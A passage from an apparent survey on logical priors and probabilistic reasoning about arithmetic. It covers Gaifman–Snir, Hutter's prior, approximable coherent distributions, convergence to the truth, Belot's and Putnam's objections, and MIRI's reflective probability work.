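Gaifman and Snir knew in 1982 that their probabilities could not be definable on the whole language. Their framework gives every arithmetical truth probability 1 from the start. The theorem above shows that assuming only the axioms of PA and the Gaifman condition leads to the same result.

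Gaifman and Snir solve this by changing what "definable" means. They call a prior definable if some arithmetical formula defines its values on elementary empirical sentences, which combine claims such as "toss 13 lands heads" using "and", "or" and "not", with no quantifiers. They justify this by pointing out that these values determine all the others.

In the simple case of independent tosses of a coin with bias p, a particular sequence with k heads and l tails has probability p^k(1 − p)^l. If p is a computable number, these values are computable, and Gaifman and Snir count the whole prior as computable. But when the coin is fair, this prior gives "toss 0 lands heads, and there are infinitely many twin primes" probability 1/2 if the twin prime conjecture is true and 0 if it is false.

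The restricted notion allowed them to compare priors. They proved, for example, that a more open-minded prior, one that gives positive probability to consistent sentences in wider classes, must have more complex values on the elementary sentences. This is informative if the uncertainty is about coins or ravens and the mathematics only describes them.

Mercier and colleagues object that the restriction defeats the purpose of having arithmetic in the language. The elementary empirical sentences contain no arithmetic apart from numerals, so a prior definable only on them is in effect a prior over a language as weak as Carnap's. As a compromise, they also consider defining the prior on arithmetical sentences up to some fixed level of the hierarchy, but the prior's complexity then rises with the level. A computable prior would cover only sentences in which every quantifier ranges over a finite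 stretch of numbers, a restriction they call draconian.

The objection seems decisive for logical priors. A purely arithmetical language has no empirical predicates and hence no elementary empirical sentences. The only prior that Gaifman and Snir's framework allows on such a language is truth, and their definition would count it as definable because the language has no elementary empirical sentences whose probabilities need defining.

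### Hutter's defence of the condition

Hutter answered Demski in Laurent's thread within a day. He said he regarded the prior from the 2012 paper as a model of induction, not of uncertainty about true but unprovable statements. He accepted that once the prior is conditioned on Peano's axioms, it gives probability 1 to every sentence true of the standard natural numbers, including the one Gödel used to show that arithmetic is incomplete. He suggested that someone unsure whether 1 + 1 = 2 should treat the axioms as hypotheses and individual sums and products as data, and that the posterior would then converge to 1.

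His second point was that the prior is "a theoretical gold standard to approximate and aim at". He compared it with Ray Solomonoff's prior for predicting sequences of symbols, which gives more weight to sequences that short computer programs generate. Solomonoff's prior is also uncomputable but is approximable. Hutter conceded that his own prior is much worse in this respect, since it lies outside the arithmetical hierarchy, but maintained that it is inductively more powerful.

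The aims and examples of Hutter and colleagues fit this account. Their requirements for a prior include learning in the limit and the confirmation of universal hypotheses. Their example agent receives one observation per second and wonders whether all ravens are black. When they discuss the natural numbers, they fix the standard interpretation and let only an added predicate vary, much as Gaifman and Snir did. Their explanation of non-dogmatism fits less well. They say in their introduction that whatever has not been proved false retains a small chance of being true, but conditional on the axioms of PA, their prior gives the negation of Con(PA) probability 0, although PA does not refute that sentence.

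Hutter's claim about the axioms is easy to check. Let A be the conjunction of the few axioms that fix the basic operations. A is true of the ordinary numbers, so the prior of Hutter and colleagues gives it positive probability. Conditioning on A preserves the Gaifman condition and gives every true checkable instance probability 1. By the induction on quantifiers, P(φ given A) is then 1 if φ is true and 0 if it is false. The unconditioned prior can give φ a probability strictly between 0 and 1, but it still determines whether φ is true, because P(φ and A) equals P(A) if φ is true and 0 if it is false.

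This makes it hard to see how to approximate the gold standard. Hutter and colleagues point out that finding the prior's values for a few sentences, to a given accuracy, would require only finitely many decisions about which sentences have a separating model, one in which every exception to a universal claim has a name. They know that whether a sentence has such a model is undecidable, but suggest that even an asymptotic method of answering may be useful. No such method can cover every sentence. "A and φ" has a separating model exactly when φ is true, so a program whose guesses always converged to the right answer would converge to the truth about every arithmetical sentence, which no program can do. A method could still work for some sentences, and Hutter's reply asked for the condition to hold at least for "hypotheses of practical interest".

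The defence succeeds as an account of ideal learning about ravens by someone who already knows all of arithmetic. It does not help a reasoner who is uncertain about arithmetic, which is the case Demski had in mind.

### Completing PA one sentence at a time

Mercier and colleagues give up the Gaifman condition and keep coherence. Deleting the condition from Gaifman and Snir's axioms would not be enough, because those axioms already give probability 1 to whatever is true in all worlds with the ordinary numbers. They therefore replace truth with provability in PA, which yields the definition of coherence used here. Some coherent distributions are approximable, and the simplest comes from a standard way of building a completion of PA:

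1. List all the sentences as φ1, φ2, φ3 and so on, and start with the axioms of PA.
2. Take the next sentence on the list. If the sentences accepted so far do not refute it, accept it. Otherwise accept its negation.
3. Repeat step 2 for ever.

No step introduces a contradiction, and every sentence or its negation is eventually added, so the result is a completion. Assigning probability 1 to its members and 0 to all other sentences gives a coherent distribution. Solomon Feferman observed in 1960 that one can define such completions within arithmetic.

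A program cannot carry out step 2 exactly, because it cannot decide in general whether a refutation exists. It can guess by running through the first s sentences at stage s and looking only for refutations of length at most s. Suppose φ1 is "program A never halts", φ2 is "program A halts", and A halts after a long time. The program first accepts both sentences. It soon finds that φ1 refutes φ2, and rejects φ2. When it finds the proof that A halts, it rejects φ1 and accepts φ2 again.

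If 1 means "accept" and 0 means "reject", the guesses in this example run 11, 10, 01. As long as the earlier answers stay the same, a longer search can only turn up more refutations and change a 1 into a 0. The answers to the first n sentences, read as a binary number, can therefore only fall, so they change at most 2^n − 1 times and then stay fixed. This makes the distribution approximable. The answers to the first ten sentences change at most 1,023 times, but nothing indicates how long the program must wait for the next change.

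The completion depends on the order in which the sentences are listed. If Con(PA) comes first, the construction adds it. If the negation of Con(PA) comes first, the construction adds that instead, since PA does not refute it, and never removes it. Any computable ordering produces a completion that is definable in arithmetic, but the set of true arithmetical sentences is not definable in arithmetic, so no computable ordering makes all the answers true.

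A distribution with only the values 0 and 1 cannot learn anything, as Mercier and colleagues acknowledge. They get a more useful one by taking a weighted average of several runs of the construction from different starting points. For instance, one run can add "raven 0 is black" to the axioms and another can add its negation. The average of finitely many approximable distributions is approximable. In pure arithmetic, one can average a completion built from PA with Con(PA) and one built from PA with the negation of Con(PA).

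Finite averages still assign probability 1 to some sentences that PA does not prove. By Gödel's theorem, PA and Con(PA) together leave some sentence undecided. Let ψ be whichever of that sentence and its negation the first completion contains. Both completions then contain "if Con(PA), then ψ", the first because it contains ψ and the second because it contains the negation of Con(PA). This implication therefore has probability 1, although PA does not prove it.

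Averaging infinitely many completions avoids the problem. Running the construction with the ith sentence moved to the front of the list gives the ith completion, which has weight 2⁻ⁱ in the average. Every sentence consistent with PA now has positive probability, because at least one completion contains it. A program can approximate the average at stage n by using its current guesses for the first n completions and ignoring the rest, whose total weight is 2⁻ⁿ. Demski's sampling process, started from the axioms of PA, achieves the same by drawing sentences at random.

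### Why no computable distribution is coherent

Mercier and colleagues also show that one cannot strengthen "approximable" to "computable". They prove this by turning a coherent distribution into a completion of PA in two steps.

The first step builds a sequence of sentences. P(φ1) and P(not φ1) add up to 1, so at least one is positive. We calculate both to increasing accuracy until one is visibly above 0, and call the corresponding sentence ψ1. The probabilities of "ψ1 and φ2" and "ψ1 and not φ2" add up to P(ψ1), which is positive, so the same search must end again and give ψ2. Continuing in this way yields ψ1, ψ2, ψ3 and so on, where every finite conjunction has positive probability. At each step we must take whichever option the search finds first. A rule such as "take φ2 unless its probability is 0" would fail, since no finite calculation can show that a number is exactly 0.

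The second step shows that these sentences form a completion of PA. If PA refuted one of the finite conjunctions, coherence would give that conjunction probability 0, but each has positive probability. So PA refutes none of them, and the whole sequence is consistent with PA because any proof of a contradiction uses only finitely many sentences. The sequence contains each sentence on the original list or its negation. It also contains every theorem of PA, because the negation of a theorem has probability 0.

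If P were computable, the search would be an ordinary program that decides membership in a completion of PA. No such program exists. For any program that answers "yes" or "no" to every sentence, there is a sentence λ that PA proves equivalent to "the program answers no to λ". If the program answers "yes" to λ, PA can verify that calculation and so refutes λ. If it answers "no", PA can verify that and so proves λ. In both cases the program is wrong about a sentence that PA settles.

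One could apply the same trick to P directly, using a sentence equivalent to "the estimate of P(λ) to within 1/4 is below 1/2". The two-step argument is longer, but it works for any coherent distribution, computable or not, so finding the values of such a distribution is always at least as hard as deciding some completion of PA.

Coherence also rules out a weaker but still helpful program, one that produces only lower bounds on P(φ) that rise towards the true value. Since P(φ) = 1 − P(not φ), a lower bound for "not φ" gives an upper bound for φ. Rising lower bounds for all sentences would therefore give falling upper bounds too, so one could compute P.

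### What a limit is worth

Mercier and colleagues conclude that approximable priors fail Putnam's second demand because nothing bounds the remaining error at any finite stage. A reasoner does not even know whether its current guess is too high or too low. Using posterior probabilities instead does not help. A conditional probability is the ratio of two approximable numbers, so it is approximable when the denominator is positive, but again with no bound on the error. Mercier and colleagues add that an inquiry is meant to start from the prior, but reaching this prior takes infinitely long.

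In statistics, by contrast, someone who estimates a coin's bias from 10,000 independent tosses knows in advance that the standard error is at most 0.005. No approximable coherent prior can have a comparable guarantee. If a program could compute, for each sentence and each desired accuracy, a stage after which the guesses stay that close to the limit, one could compute the prior to any accuracy by running the approximation to that stage. The prior would then be computable, but no coherent prior is computable.

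Still, Mercier and colleagues go too far in calling such a prior as useless as one that no arithmetical formula defines, because its finite stages provide some information. A reasoner that finds a proof of φ knows that the limit is 1, and in the construction above it also has a bound on how often its answers can still change. Their complaint is strongest for sentences that PA leaves undecided, where no proof will ever confirm a guess.

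Limits play a smaller role in work on logical uncertainty. Garrabrant and colleagues treat computable approximability as a minimum requirement. It is the first item on their list of desirable properties, and they note that it already excludes the prior of Hutter and colleagues. A logical inductor also has computable probabilities at every finite stage, and its defining criterion, which rules out certain ways of making money by betting against those probabilities, applies to the whole sequence as well as to its limit. Even so, Garrabrant and colleagues admit that its guarantees hold only in the limit or with poor bounds on the speed of convergence, and that the algorithm is impractical.

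The missing rate of convergence matters most when the limit is desirable, because the reasoner may never run long enough to benefit. A bad limit is a problem even without a known rate. If the probability of a true sentence converges to 0, it eventually falls below one in a million and stays there, however much longer the reasoner computes.

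## Almost-sure convergence to the truth and why it does not help in arithmetic

Bayesians express beliefs as probabilities and update them by conditioning on evidence. Their standard reply to worries about a badly chosen prior is that enough evidence will correct it. Gaifman and Snir proved a theorem of this kind for a language that contains arithmetic, and it assumes very little about the prior. However, the theorem does not show that a reasoner with almost any logical prior would eventually reach the truth about arithmetic.

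### The Gaifman–Snir theorem

In Gaifman and Snir's setting, worlds differ only in empirical facts, such as the results of coin tosses. Gaifman and Snir call a list of sentences separating if, for any two different worlds, at least one sentence on the list is true in one and false in the other. The atomic sentences "toss 0 lands heads", "toss 1 lands heads" and so on form a separating list, because two worlds with the same result for every toss are the same world.

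Suppose a reasoner learns, one at a time, whether each sentence on a separating list is true in the actual world w. Let E_n(w) be the first n answers. The theorem states that for every sentence ψ, as n → ∞,

P(ψ given E_n(w)) → 1 if ψ is true in w, and → 0 if ψ is false in w,

for all worlds w outside a set that P gives probability 0. Mathematicians call this almost-sure convergence. The sentence ψ can have any number of quantifiers, even if the evidence has none.

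The proof relies on the fact that the reasoner's current probability for ψ always equals the average it expects for that probability after the next answer. This makes the sequence of probabilities a martingale, so by Joseph Doob's convergence theorem it converges with probability 1. Since the evidence separates the worlds, the limit is the truth value of ψ, also with probability 1.

For example, suppose the prior gives probability 1/2 to a two-headed coin and 1/2 to a fair one. As with the black ravens, each head brings the probability of "every toss lands heads" closer to 1, and the first tail reduces it to 0. The reasoner therefore converges to the truth about this sentence in every world.

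The sentence "infinitely many tosses land heads" has prior probability 1, and no finite run of tosses changes that. In the world where every toss lands tails, the reasoner stays wrongly certain of this sentence forever. The theorem allows this because only countably many worlds contain finitely many heads, and the prior gives each of them probability 0.

The second half of the theorem applies to two priors that give probability 0 to the same sets of worlds. The largest difference between their probabilities, over all sentences, almost surely tends to 0 as evidence accumulates. Gaifman and Snir gave no bound on how long this takes. They called both halves an "inner justification" because "almost surely" means with probability 1 under the reasoner's own prior. Neither half therefore justifies the choice of prior.

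### What counts as evidence in arithmetic

The theorem holds for the twin prime conjecture, but only because priors in this framework start at the truth about arithmetic and never move.

We can leave arithmetic uncertain by using completions of PA as the worlds. The martingale argument still works, but evidence that distinguishes between the worlds is now much harder to find. Calculations cannot provide it, since all completions agree on the results of calculations.

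Stronger evidence of limited complexity does not suffice either. If we learned the truth value of every arithmetical sentence with at most 100 alternations of quantifiers and added the true ones to PA, the resulting axioms would all be true, and a formula of arithmetic would define them. If these axioms settled every sentence, their consequences would be exactly the arithmetical truths, which would then be definable, contrary to Tarski's theorem. So the axioms leave some sentence open, and two completions can agree with all this evidence yet disagree about that sentence. The same argument works for any other finite limit.

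### True arithmetic has probability zero

Suppose the oracle instead goes through a list of all arithmetical sentences and announces whether each is true. This evidence does separate the completions, so the theorem guarantees convergence for all completions outside a set of probability 0. But the oracle's answers come from one completion, true arithmetic. Every arithmetically definable coherent prior gives that completion probability 0, so the guarantee does not cover it.

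To prove this, let E_n be the conjunction of the oracle's first n answers. P(E_n) never increases, and its limit ε is the probability of true arithmetic. Suppose ε is positive, say 0.1.

1. Choose n large enough that P(E_n) is below 0.15, and keep this n fixed.
2. If a sentence φ is true, the oracle eventually says so. Some longer conjunction E_m therefore implies "φ and E_n", which gives P(φ and E_n) ≥ P(E_m) ≥ 0.1.
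3. If φ is false, the same reasoning gives P(not φ and E_n) ≥ 0.1. This leaves less than 0.05 for P(φ and E_n).
4. So φ is true exactly when P(φ and E_n) is above 0.075, and an estimate accurate to within 0.02 is enough to tell.

For other positive values of ε, the same proof works with the numbers scaled in proportion. A formula defining P would thus define arithmetical truth, which Tarski's theorem rules out, so ε must be 0. The argument also shows that any completion with positive probability is computable from P.

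Gaifman and Snir had used a similar argument for coin tosses. Their hypothesis was that toss n lands heads exactly when n is the code number of a true arithmetical sentence. A single Π2 sentence can express this by stating the rules that truth obeys, for instance that a conjunction is true exactly when both its parts are. Only one sequence of tosses satisfies the hypothesis, and every prior definable in their sense gives the hypothesis probability 0. If the hypothesis is true, a reasoner with such a prior never comes to believe it, despite being certain of every arithmetical truth from the start.

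Probability 0 has consequences for prediction, even though a fair coin also gives every infinite sequence of tosses probability 0. Suppose that the reasoner states a probability for each answer before the oracle gives it. If true arithmetic had probability 1/1024, the reasoner could give the correct answer a probability of 1/2 or less at most ten times, because each time would at least halve P(E_n), which could never fall below 1/1024.

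For a definable coherent prior that gives every E_n positive probability, such occasions never stop. If they did, one could define truth by taking the oracle's answers up to that point and then always accepting whichever answer P makes more probable, given the earlier ones. So the reasoner never becomes reliably right about the next sentence, even though it is right about each sentence once it has heard the answer.

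### Belot's objection

Belot (2013) argues in *Bayesian Orgulity* that convergence theorems are a liability for Bayesianism. In one of his examples, a reasoner sees an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s, one digit at a time, and must judge whether the whole sequence is periodic. The reasoner succeeds if its probability for "periodic" eventually stays on the correct side of 1/2. Belot calls a prior open-minded if, whatever the reasoner has seen so far, some further digits would bring this probability to at least 1/2 and others would bring it below 1/2.

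An adversary can defeat any open-minded prior by showing digits that raise the probability to at least 1/2, then digits that lower it below 1/2, and so on forever. Such sequences are also typical in a topological sense. If two players take turns adding finite blocks of digits, either of them can ensure that the finished sequence defeats the prior. Yet every prior gives probability 0 to the set of sequences on which it fails. Belot points out that other methods of guessing face the same difficulty, but only Bayesians must be certain that they will succeed, which he considers arrogant.

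Belot rejects two defences. One is to dismiss the troublesome sequences as sceptical scenarios, like the hypothesis that all experience is a dream. But in this task the digits eventually refute every false hypothesis about the sequence, so the troublesome sequences are ordinary possibilities. The other defence is to forbid open-minded priors. He replies that someone observing a possibly chaotic physical system need not think that any finite record could permanently settle whether its behaviour is periodic.

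Huttegger, in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds*, replies that Belot's worry largely disappears if convergence concerns learning from an arbitrarily large but finite number of observations. Adam Elga proposed in 2016 that Bayesians could give up countable additivity, which would allow them to doubt that they will converge. Computable reasoners cannot take this option, because Lopez-Wild proves in *Computable Bayesian Epistemology* that no merely finitely additive probability measure is computable. Zaffora Blando (2024), in *Pride and Probability*, identifies several classes of problem for which convergence is topologically typical, but finds that failures of Belot's kind return once the problems are complex enough.

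These replies may weaken the charge for empirical questions, but they do not help with logical priors. On Huttegger's reading, the reasoner can be 99% sure of being close to the truth about a given sentence after some finite number of answers. But that 99% is the probability of a set of completions, and true arithmetic may not be in that set. Elga's proposal does not help either, because the proof that P(E_n) tends to 0 uses only finite additivity.

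Belot's objection is stronger in arithmetic. His reasoner does not know which sequence nature will produce and may happen to get one on which it converges to the truth. In arithmetic, the sequence of correct answers is already fixed, and a definable coherent prior gives it probability 0.

### Convergence on random data

Theorems about almost-sure convergence usually don't specify the set of exceptions. Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2024), in *Algorithmic Randomness, Effective Disintegrations, and Rates of Convergence to the Truth*, identify this set for reasoners with computable priors. They use the theory of algorithmic randomness, which counts a sequence of observations, or data stream, as random relative to a prior if no effective test of a certain kind shows it to be atypical. For example, a stream with two heads for every tail is not random relative to a fair coin. The binary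 digits of π are not random either, because a program can predict every digit.

Different kinds of test give different notions of randomness. For one of these, Schnorr randomness, Huttegger and colleagues prove that a stream is random exactly when the reasoner's estimates on it converge to the truth for every quantity in a certain class. These are the non-negative quantities that a program can approximate from below and whose average under the prior is computable. On some random streams, the convergence has a computable rate. If the averages only have to be finite, then in some settings every stream on which the estimates converge for the whole wider class has some quantity for which no computable rate exists. The proof builds the halting problem into the rate.

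In *Bayesian Convergence for Computably Bounded Agents*, Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2025) use these results against sceptical arguments about convergence. Their central reply to Belot, already given in their 2024 paper, is that if a computable reasoner fails to converge for some quantity in the class, it must be seeing a stream that an effective test can identify as atypical by the reasoner's own standards.

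Random data can help an agent learn because it obeys statistical laws, such as the convergence of the frequency of heads. Zaffora Blando, in *Bayesian Merging of Opinions and Algorithmic Randomness*, explains that these laws make random streams regular on a large scale, although the streams have no local patterns to exploit. *Patterns and Probabilities* (Zaffora Blando 2020) shows that they are exactly the streams from which non-probabilistic computable methods cannot extrapolate any pattern.

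This work locates the failures, but it gives no reason to expect that the actual stream will be random. For coin tosses, there is such a reason if the physical chances match the prior, because the stream will then be random with chance 1.

There is no such reason in arithmetic, because no chance process generates the truth values of its sentences. There is only one list of correct answers, and repeating the inquiry would produce the same list. The theorems do not apply directly either, since they assume a computable prior and no coherent logical prior is computable.

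By a strict enough standard, the correct list does not look random relative to a definable coherent prior. Gaifman and Snir count a world as random if it satisfies every sentence of probability 1 in some chosen class. Suppose the tosses record the answers to all arithmetical sentences and the class includes the Σ2 sentences. Then "The tosses do not match arithmetical truth" is a Σ2 sentence with probability 1, but it is false of the correct list.

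### Putnam's diagonal argument

Computable predictors also fail on much simpler data. Putnam showed, in a critique of Carnap's inductive logic, that for every computable predictor there is a computable sequence that it fails to learn. He constructs the sequence by running the predictor and always choosing a next digit that it does not predict.

For example, if k of the first n digits were 1s, Laplace's rule of succession gives the next digit probability (k + 1)/(n + 2) of being 1. Let the next digit be 1 if this probability is at most 1/2, and 0 otherwise.

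| Digit | Rule's probability for a 1 | Actual digit | Probability given to actual digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 2nd | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 3rd | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 4th | 3/5 | 0 | 2/5 |
| 5th | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 6th | 4/7 | 0 | 3/7 |

The result is 101010..., which a child could continue, but Laplace's rule never gives the correct next digit a probability above 1/2.

For other predictors, a program may only be able to estimate the probabilities, so it cannot always tell whether one is exactly 1/2. Gaifman and Snir therefore allow a small margin. For any computable prior and any whole number k, they construct a computable sequence in which each digit has a probability of at most 1/2 + 1/k, given the digits before it. With k = 10, the first 20 digits together have a probability of at most 0.6²⁰, or about 0.00004. This bound approaches 0 as the number of digits grows, so the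 hypothesis that the data follow this sequence forever has probability 0.

A prior that is just as easy to define can give this hypothesis probability 1, and averaging the two priors removes the blind spot. But the average is also computable, so the construction produces another sequence that the average cannot learn. Gaifman and Snir show that a prior one level higher in the arithmetical hierarchy can cover every hypothesis that any prior on the level below gives positive probability. That prior still has blind spots at the higher level.

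Solomonoff's theory of prediction was an attempt to find a universal prior for computable data. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, argues that a generalisation of Putnam's argument defeats this attempt, and that Putnam had already exposed the underlying conflict between two demands of computability. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, finds a related problem with computable approximations to the theory, which do not always converge to the same predictions when they are based on different programming languages. This undercuts the defenders' claim that the choice of language, which affects the prior, ceases to matter as data accumulate.

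Putnam's argument constructs a different sequence for each predictor, and another predictor can learn that sequence. In arithmetic, the single sequence of correct answers defeats every definable coherent prior, so moving up the hierarchy does not help. But the argument from Tarski's theorem depends on including sentences of every complexity. Truth for universal sentences alone is definable in arithmetic, so the argument does not rule out a definable coherent prior that gives every true universal sentence probability 1.

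## What belief in every true universal sentence would give

Some definable, coherent priors give probability 1 to every true universal sentence. The construction that completes PA one sentence at a time produces such a prior if it starts from PA together with all the true universal sentences. Chao and Seraji (2016), in *Gödel's second incompleteness theorem for Σ_n-definable theories*, build completions this way from larger and larger sets of true sentences. The completion built from the true universal sentences has a definition one level above those of the approximable priors.

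The question of whether an approximable distribution could do the same arose at the July 2013 MIRI workshop, where participants spent about a day on Demski's 2012 prior. The prior's main fault was that the probability it assigns to a universal sentence never approaches 1. The full Gaifman condition would fix this but is far from approximable. Mercier and colleagues later dropped the condition, whereas Demski proposed keeping its lowest level, Π1 convergence, which requires every true universal sentence to have limiting probability 1.

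For a coherent distribution, Π1 convergence is the Gaifman condition restricted to formulas φ(x) whose instances a computation can check. PA proves or refutes every instance of such a formula, so the restricted condition constrains only the probability of the universal sentence.

Coherence then gives every true Σ2 sentence probability 1 as well. A true sentence "there is an x such that for every y, R(x, y)" has some true instance, say "for every y, R(17, y)". That instance is universal, so it has probability 1, and because it implies the Σ2 sentence, that sentence must also have probability 1. Π1 convergence does not guarantee that a Π2 sentence, such as the twin prime conjecture, has probability 1 even when all its instances do.

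A single universal sentence is easy to get right in the limit. Godziszewski, in *Experimental Logic as a Model of Developement of Mathematical Knowledge*, describes how to do this for the claim that an axiom system is consistent, which is to answer "yes" until a contradiction turns up. As with the guesses about halting, the answer changes at most once. Fitting these answers into one coherent distribution over sentences of every form is hard.

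### Believing in consistency

For any axiom system T whose axioms a program can recognise, "T is consistent", written Con(T), is a universal sentence, as it is for PA. Con(T) can use any contradiction in place of 0 = 1, because an inconsistent system proves every statement (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*). A coherent reasoner with Π1 convergence gives Con(T) limiting probability 1 if T is consistent, and 0 if T is inconsistent, because PA then proves the inconsistency.

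This covers systems much stronger than PA. ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, is about sets, but Con(ZFC) is a claim about numbers. The reasoner need not accept a system's axioms to believe that they are consistent. For example, PA together with the negation of Con(PA) is consistent, so the reasoner becomes sure that this system is consistent and that its extra axiom is false.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem might seem to forbid this. If T is consistent, contains PA and has axioms that a program can recognise, then T does not prove Con(T). The proof in the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* runs roughly as follows:

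1. Construct a sentence G that T proves equivalent to "T does not prove G".
2. If T proved G, it would also prove "T proves G", and hence the negation of G. So if T is consistent, it does not prove G.
3. T is strong enough to carry out step 2 itself, so it proves "if Con(T), then G".
4. If T proved Con(T), it would therefore prove G, and by step 2 it would be inconsistent.

Someone who trusts T can add Con(T) as a new axiom, but the enlarged system does not prove its own consistency either. The theorem still applies however many times one repeats this step, and even if one combines the whole infinite sequence of systems into one. A reasoner with Π1 convergence would come to believe all of these consistency statements without anyone adding an axiom. Demski's first motive was that an AI built on such a distribution would eventually recognise the consistency of whatever axioms it started with,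 and could gain logical strength over time.

This is consistent with Gödel's theorem, which limits what T proves, because a probability that tends to 1 is not a proof. Suppose that after checking n possible proofs without finding a contradiction, the reasoner gives Con(T) probability 1 − 1/(n + 2). After a million checks it is about 99.9999% sure that T is consistent. It would be equally sure about an inconsistent system whose first contradiction is the two-millionth proof on the list. No program can list the sentences with limiting probability 1, because the universal sentences on that list would be exactly the true ones, which no program can list.

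Incompleteness still applies at the next level, to Π2 sentences. Chao and Seraji prove that PA together with all true universal sentences does not prove its own consistency. The combined system's consistency amounts to the claim that every program PA proves to halt does halt, which is a Π2 sentence. For each program, a coherent reasoner with Π1 convergence is certain of the corresponding instance, because either the program halts, which PA proves, or PA never proves that it halts, which is a true universal sentence. But the reasoner need not believe the claim about all programs.

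### Knowing one's own probabilities

Demski also considered an objection to this motive. The reasoner is a sequence of guesses that converges to a distribution, not an axiom system, and claims about convergence need more quantifiers than claims about consistency. A reasoner could therefore believe that every consistent system is consistent and still have no confidence in its own judgements.

Believing true Σ2 sentences resolves much of this. Let P_y(S) be the reasoner's stage-y estimate of the probability of S. A program computes these estimates, so we can describe them in arithmetic. Suppose they converge to 0.8.

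1. The guesses eventually stay above 0.7, say from stage 5,000 on.
2. "For every y from 5,000 on, P_y(S) is above 0.7" is then a true universal sentence, because a program can check each case. Π1 convergence gives it probability 1.
3. This sentence implies "there is a stage from which P_y(S) stays above 0.7", so coherence gives that Σ2 sentence probability 1 too.

A number like 5,000 has to exist, but the reasoner does not have to know it. The same argument works for upper bounds, so whenever the limiting probability of S lies strictly between two fractions a and b, the reasoner is certain, in the limit, that its guesses will settle between a and b.

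Demski claimed only that true Σ2 sentences get probability 1. False ones need not get probability 0, because their negations are true Π2 sentences, and Π1 convergence does not require those to get probability 1. The reasoner may therefore put some trust in a bound that does not hold.

For example, Gödel's method produces a self-referential sentence λ that PA proves equivalent to "from some stage on, the probability of λ stays below 30%".

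- If the limiting probability of λ were below 30%, λ would be a true Σ2 sentence and have probability 1.
- If it were above 30%, the reasoner would be certain that its guesses for λ eventually stay above 30%. That contradicts λ, so λ would have probability 0.

The limit must therefore be exactly 30%. λ is false, because a true Σ2 sentence would have probability 1. The guesses approach 30% but never stay below it permanently, and the reasoner gives probability 30% to the false claim that they do.

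Such errors can occur only when the limiting probability of S is exactly c, however. Suppose the reasoner gives positive probability to "the guesses for S eventually stay above c". If the limiting probability of S were below c, the reasoner would be certain that the guesses eventually stay below c, and so would give the first claim probability zero. The limit is therefore at least c. Demski's one direction thus implies a weakened converse, in which "above" becomes "at least".

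With 50% in place of 30%, the same argument forces a probability of exactly one half, which is impossible for a reasoner who only answers yes or no. Godziszewski presents a more general theorem, which Jeroslow proved in 1975, that any consistent, approximable theory that contains PA and is closed under logical deduction lacks some true universal sentence. Believing in one's own consistency is easier. If Con(PA) comes first on the list, the approximable completion from the step-by-step construction contains a sentence that expresses the completion's own consistency. This is possible because PA proves that if PA is consistent, the construction never introduces a contradiction. Chao and Seraji prove a general version of this fact and note that Jeroslow had already given an example.

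Intermediate probabilities avoid the contradiction about λ, but Sawin proved at the 2013 workshop that every coherent approximable distribution with Π1 convergence assigns probability 0 to some true Π2 sentences.

### The probabilistic reflection principle

Demski noticed that this self-knowledge closely resembles a principle from an earlier MIRI workshop. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) introduced the principle as a loophole in Tarski's theorem. In the paper, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed that a language without its own truth predicate can still contain a symbol for its own probabilities.

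Their motive came from AI research. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, explained that a mathematical system can prove only weaker systems sound. If an AI rewrote its own code only after proving that the new version reasoned soundly, each version would seem to need a weaker system than the last.

Christiano and his co-authors add a symbol P to the language and look for a coherent distribution over all sentences, including those that contain the symbol. They require that for every sentence φ and all fractions a and b,

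if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

The first P(φ) is the actual probability of φ, and the one inside quotation marks is part of a sentence in the language. A distribution that meets this requirement is called reflective.

The implication cannot hold in both directions. *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* shows why using a sentence G equivalent to "P(G) < 1". If P(G) were below 1, the distribution would assign probability 1 to "P(G) < 1" and hence to G, which is a contradiction. So P(G) must be 1. The distribution then also assigns probability 1 to "P(G) < 1", and if the implication held in reverse, P(G) would be less than 1, again a contradiction.

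Yudkowsky's example is "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." The statement is true for someone who assigns it 29% and false for someone who assigns it 30%. A reflective distribution assigns it exactly 30%, by the same reasoning as for λ, but leaves slight uncertainty about that value. It assigns probability 1 to the value lying between 0.2999 and 0.30001, with about a 30% chance that it is slightly under 0.3 and a 70% chance that it is slightly over. The distribution can thus represent its own probabilities to any desired precision, but not always exactly.

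To prove that such distributions exist, Christiano and his co-authors assign to each coherent distribution Q the set of coherent distributions that are certain of every true bound on Q's probabilities. Each set is non-empty and convex, meaning it contains every weighted average of its members. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then yields a distribution that belongs to its own set and is therefore certain of every true bound on its own probabilities. The theorem gives no way to calculate this distribution. Demski's argument instead starts from a distribution that a program approximates. It needs no new symbol, since arithmetic can already describe the program, but it assumes Π1 convergence.

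A reflective distribution assigns probability 1 to each true bound separately, which is weaker than assigning probability 1 to the general principle. The *Walkthrough* reports that a contradiction follows if the distribution assigns probability 1 to the general statement of its own reflective consistency. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* extends this to any positive probability, for the combined claim that the distribution is coherent and satisfies a version of the principle stated inside the language. The work had been prompted by a hope that a reasoner could start with a little trust in the principle and gain more reflective power by repeatedly conditioning on it, but the result ruled this out.

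### No weight on standard theories

Benja Fallenstein discovered a further consequence of the uncertainty about exact values, which concerns complete theories in the language with the added symbol P. Such a theory is standard if it contains all of true arithmetic and there is a function f from sentences to numbers between 0 and 1 such that the theory contains "a < P(φ) < b" exactly when a < f(φ) < b. The function f need not be the distribution under study.

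Let T be a consistent theory that extends PA, and let P be a coherent, reflective distribution that gives every theorem of T probability 1. By Fallenstein's theorem, P gives probability 0 to every set of standard theories. The proof uses a sentence G that is equivalent to "P(G) < 1" and has probability 1.

1. The probability of G is above 1/2, above 2/3, above 3/4 and so on, so by the reflection principle, P is certain of "P(G) > 1 − 1/k" for k = 2, 3, 4 and so on.
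2. The measure on completions is countably additive. Each of these sentences fails only on a set of weight 0, so the completions that contain all of them, together with G, have total weight 1.
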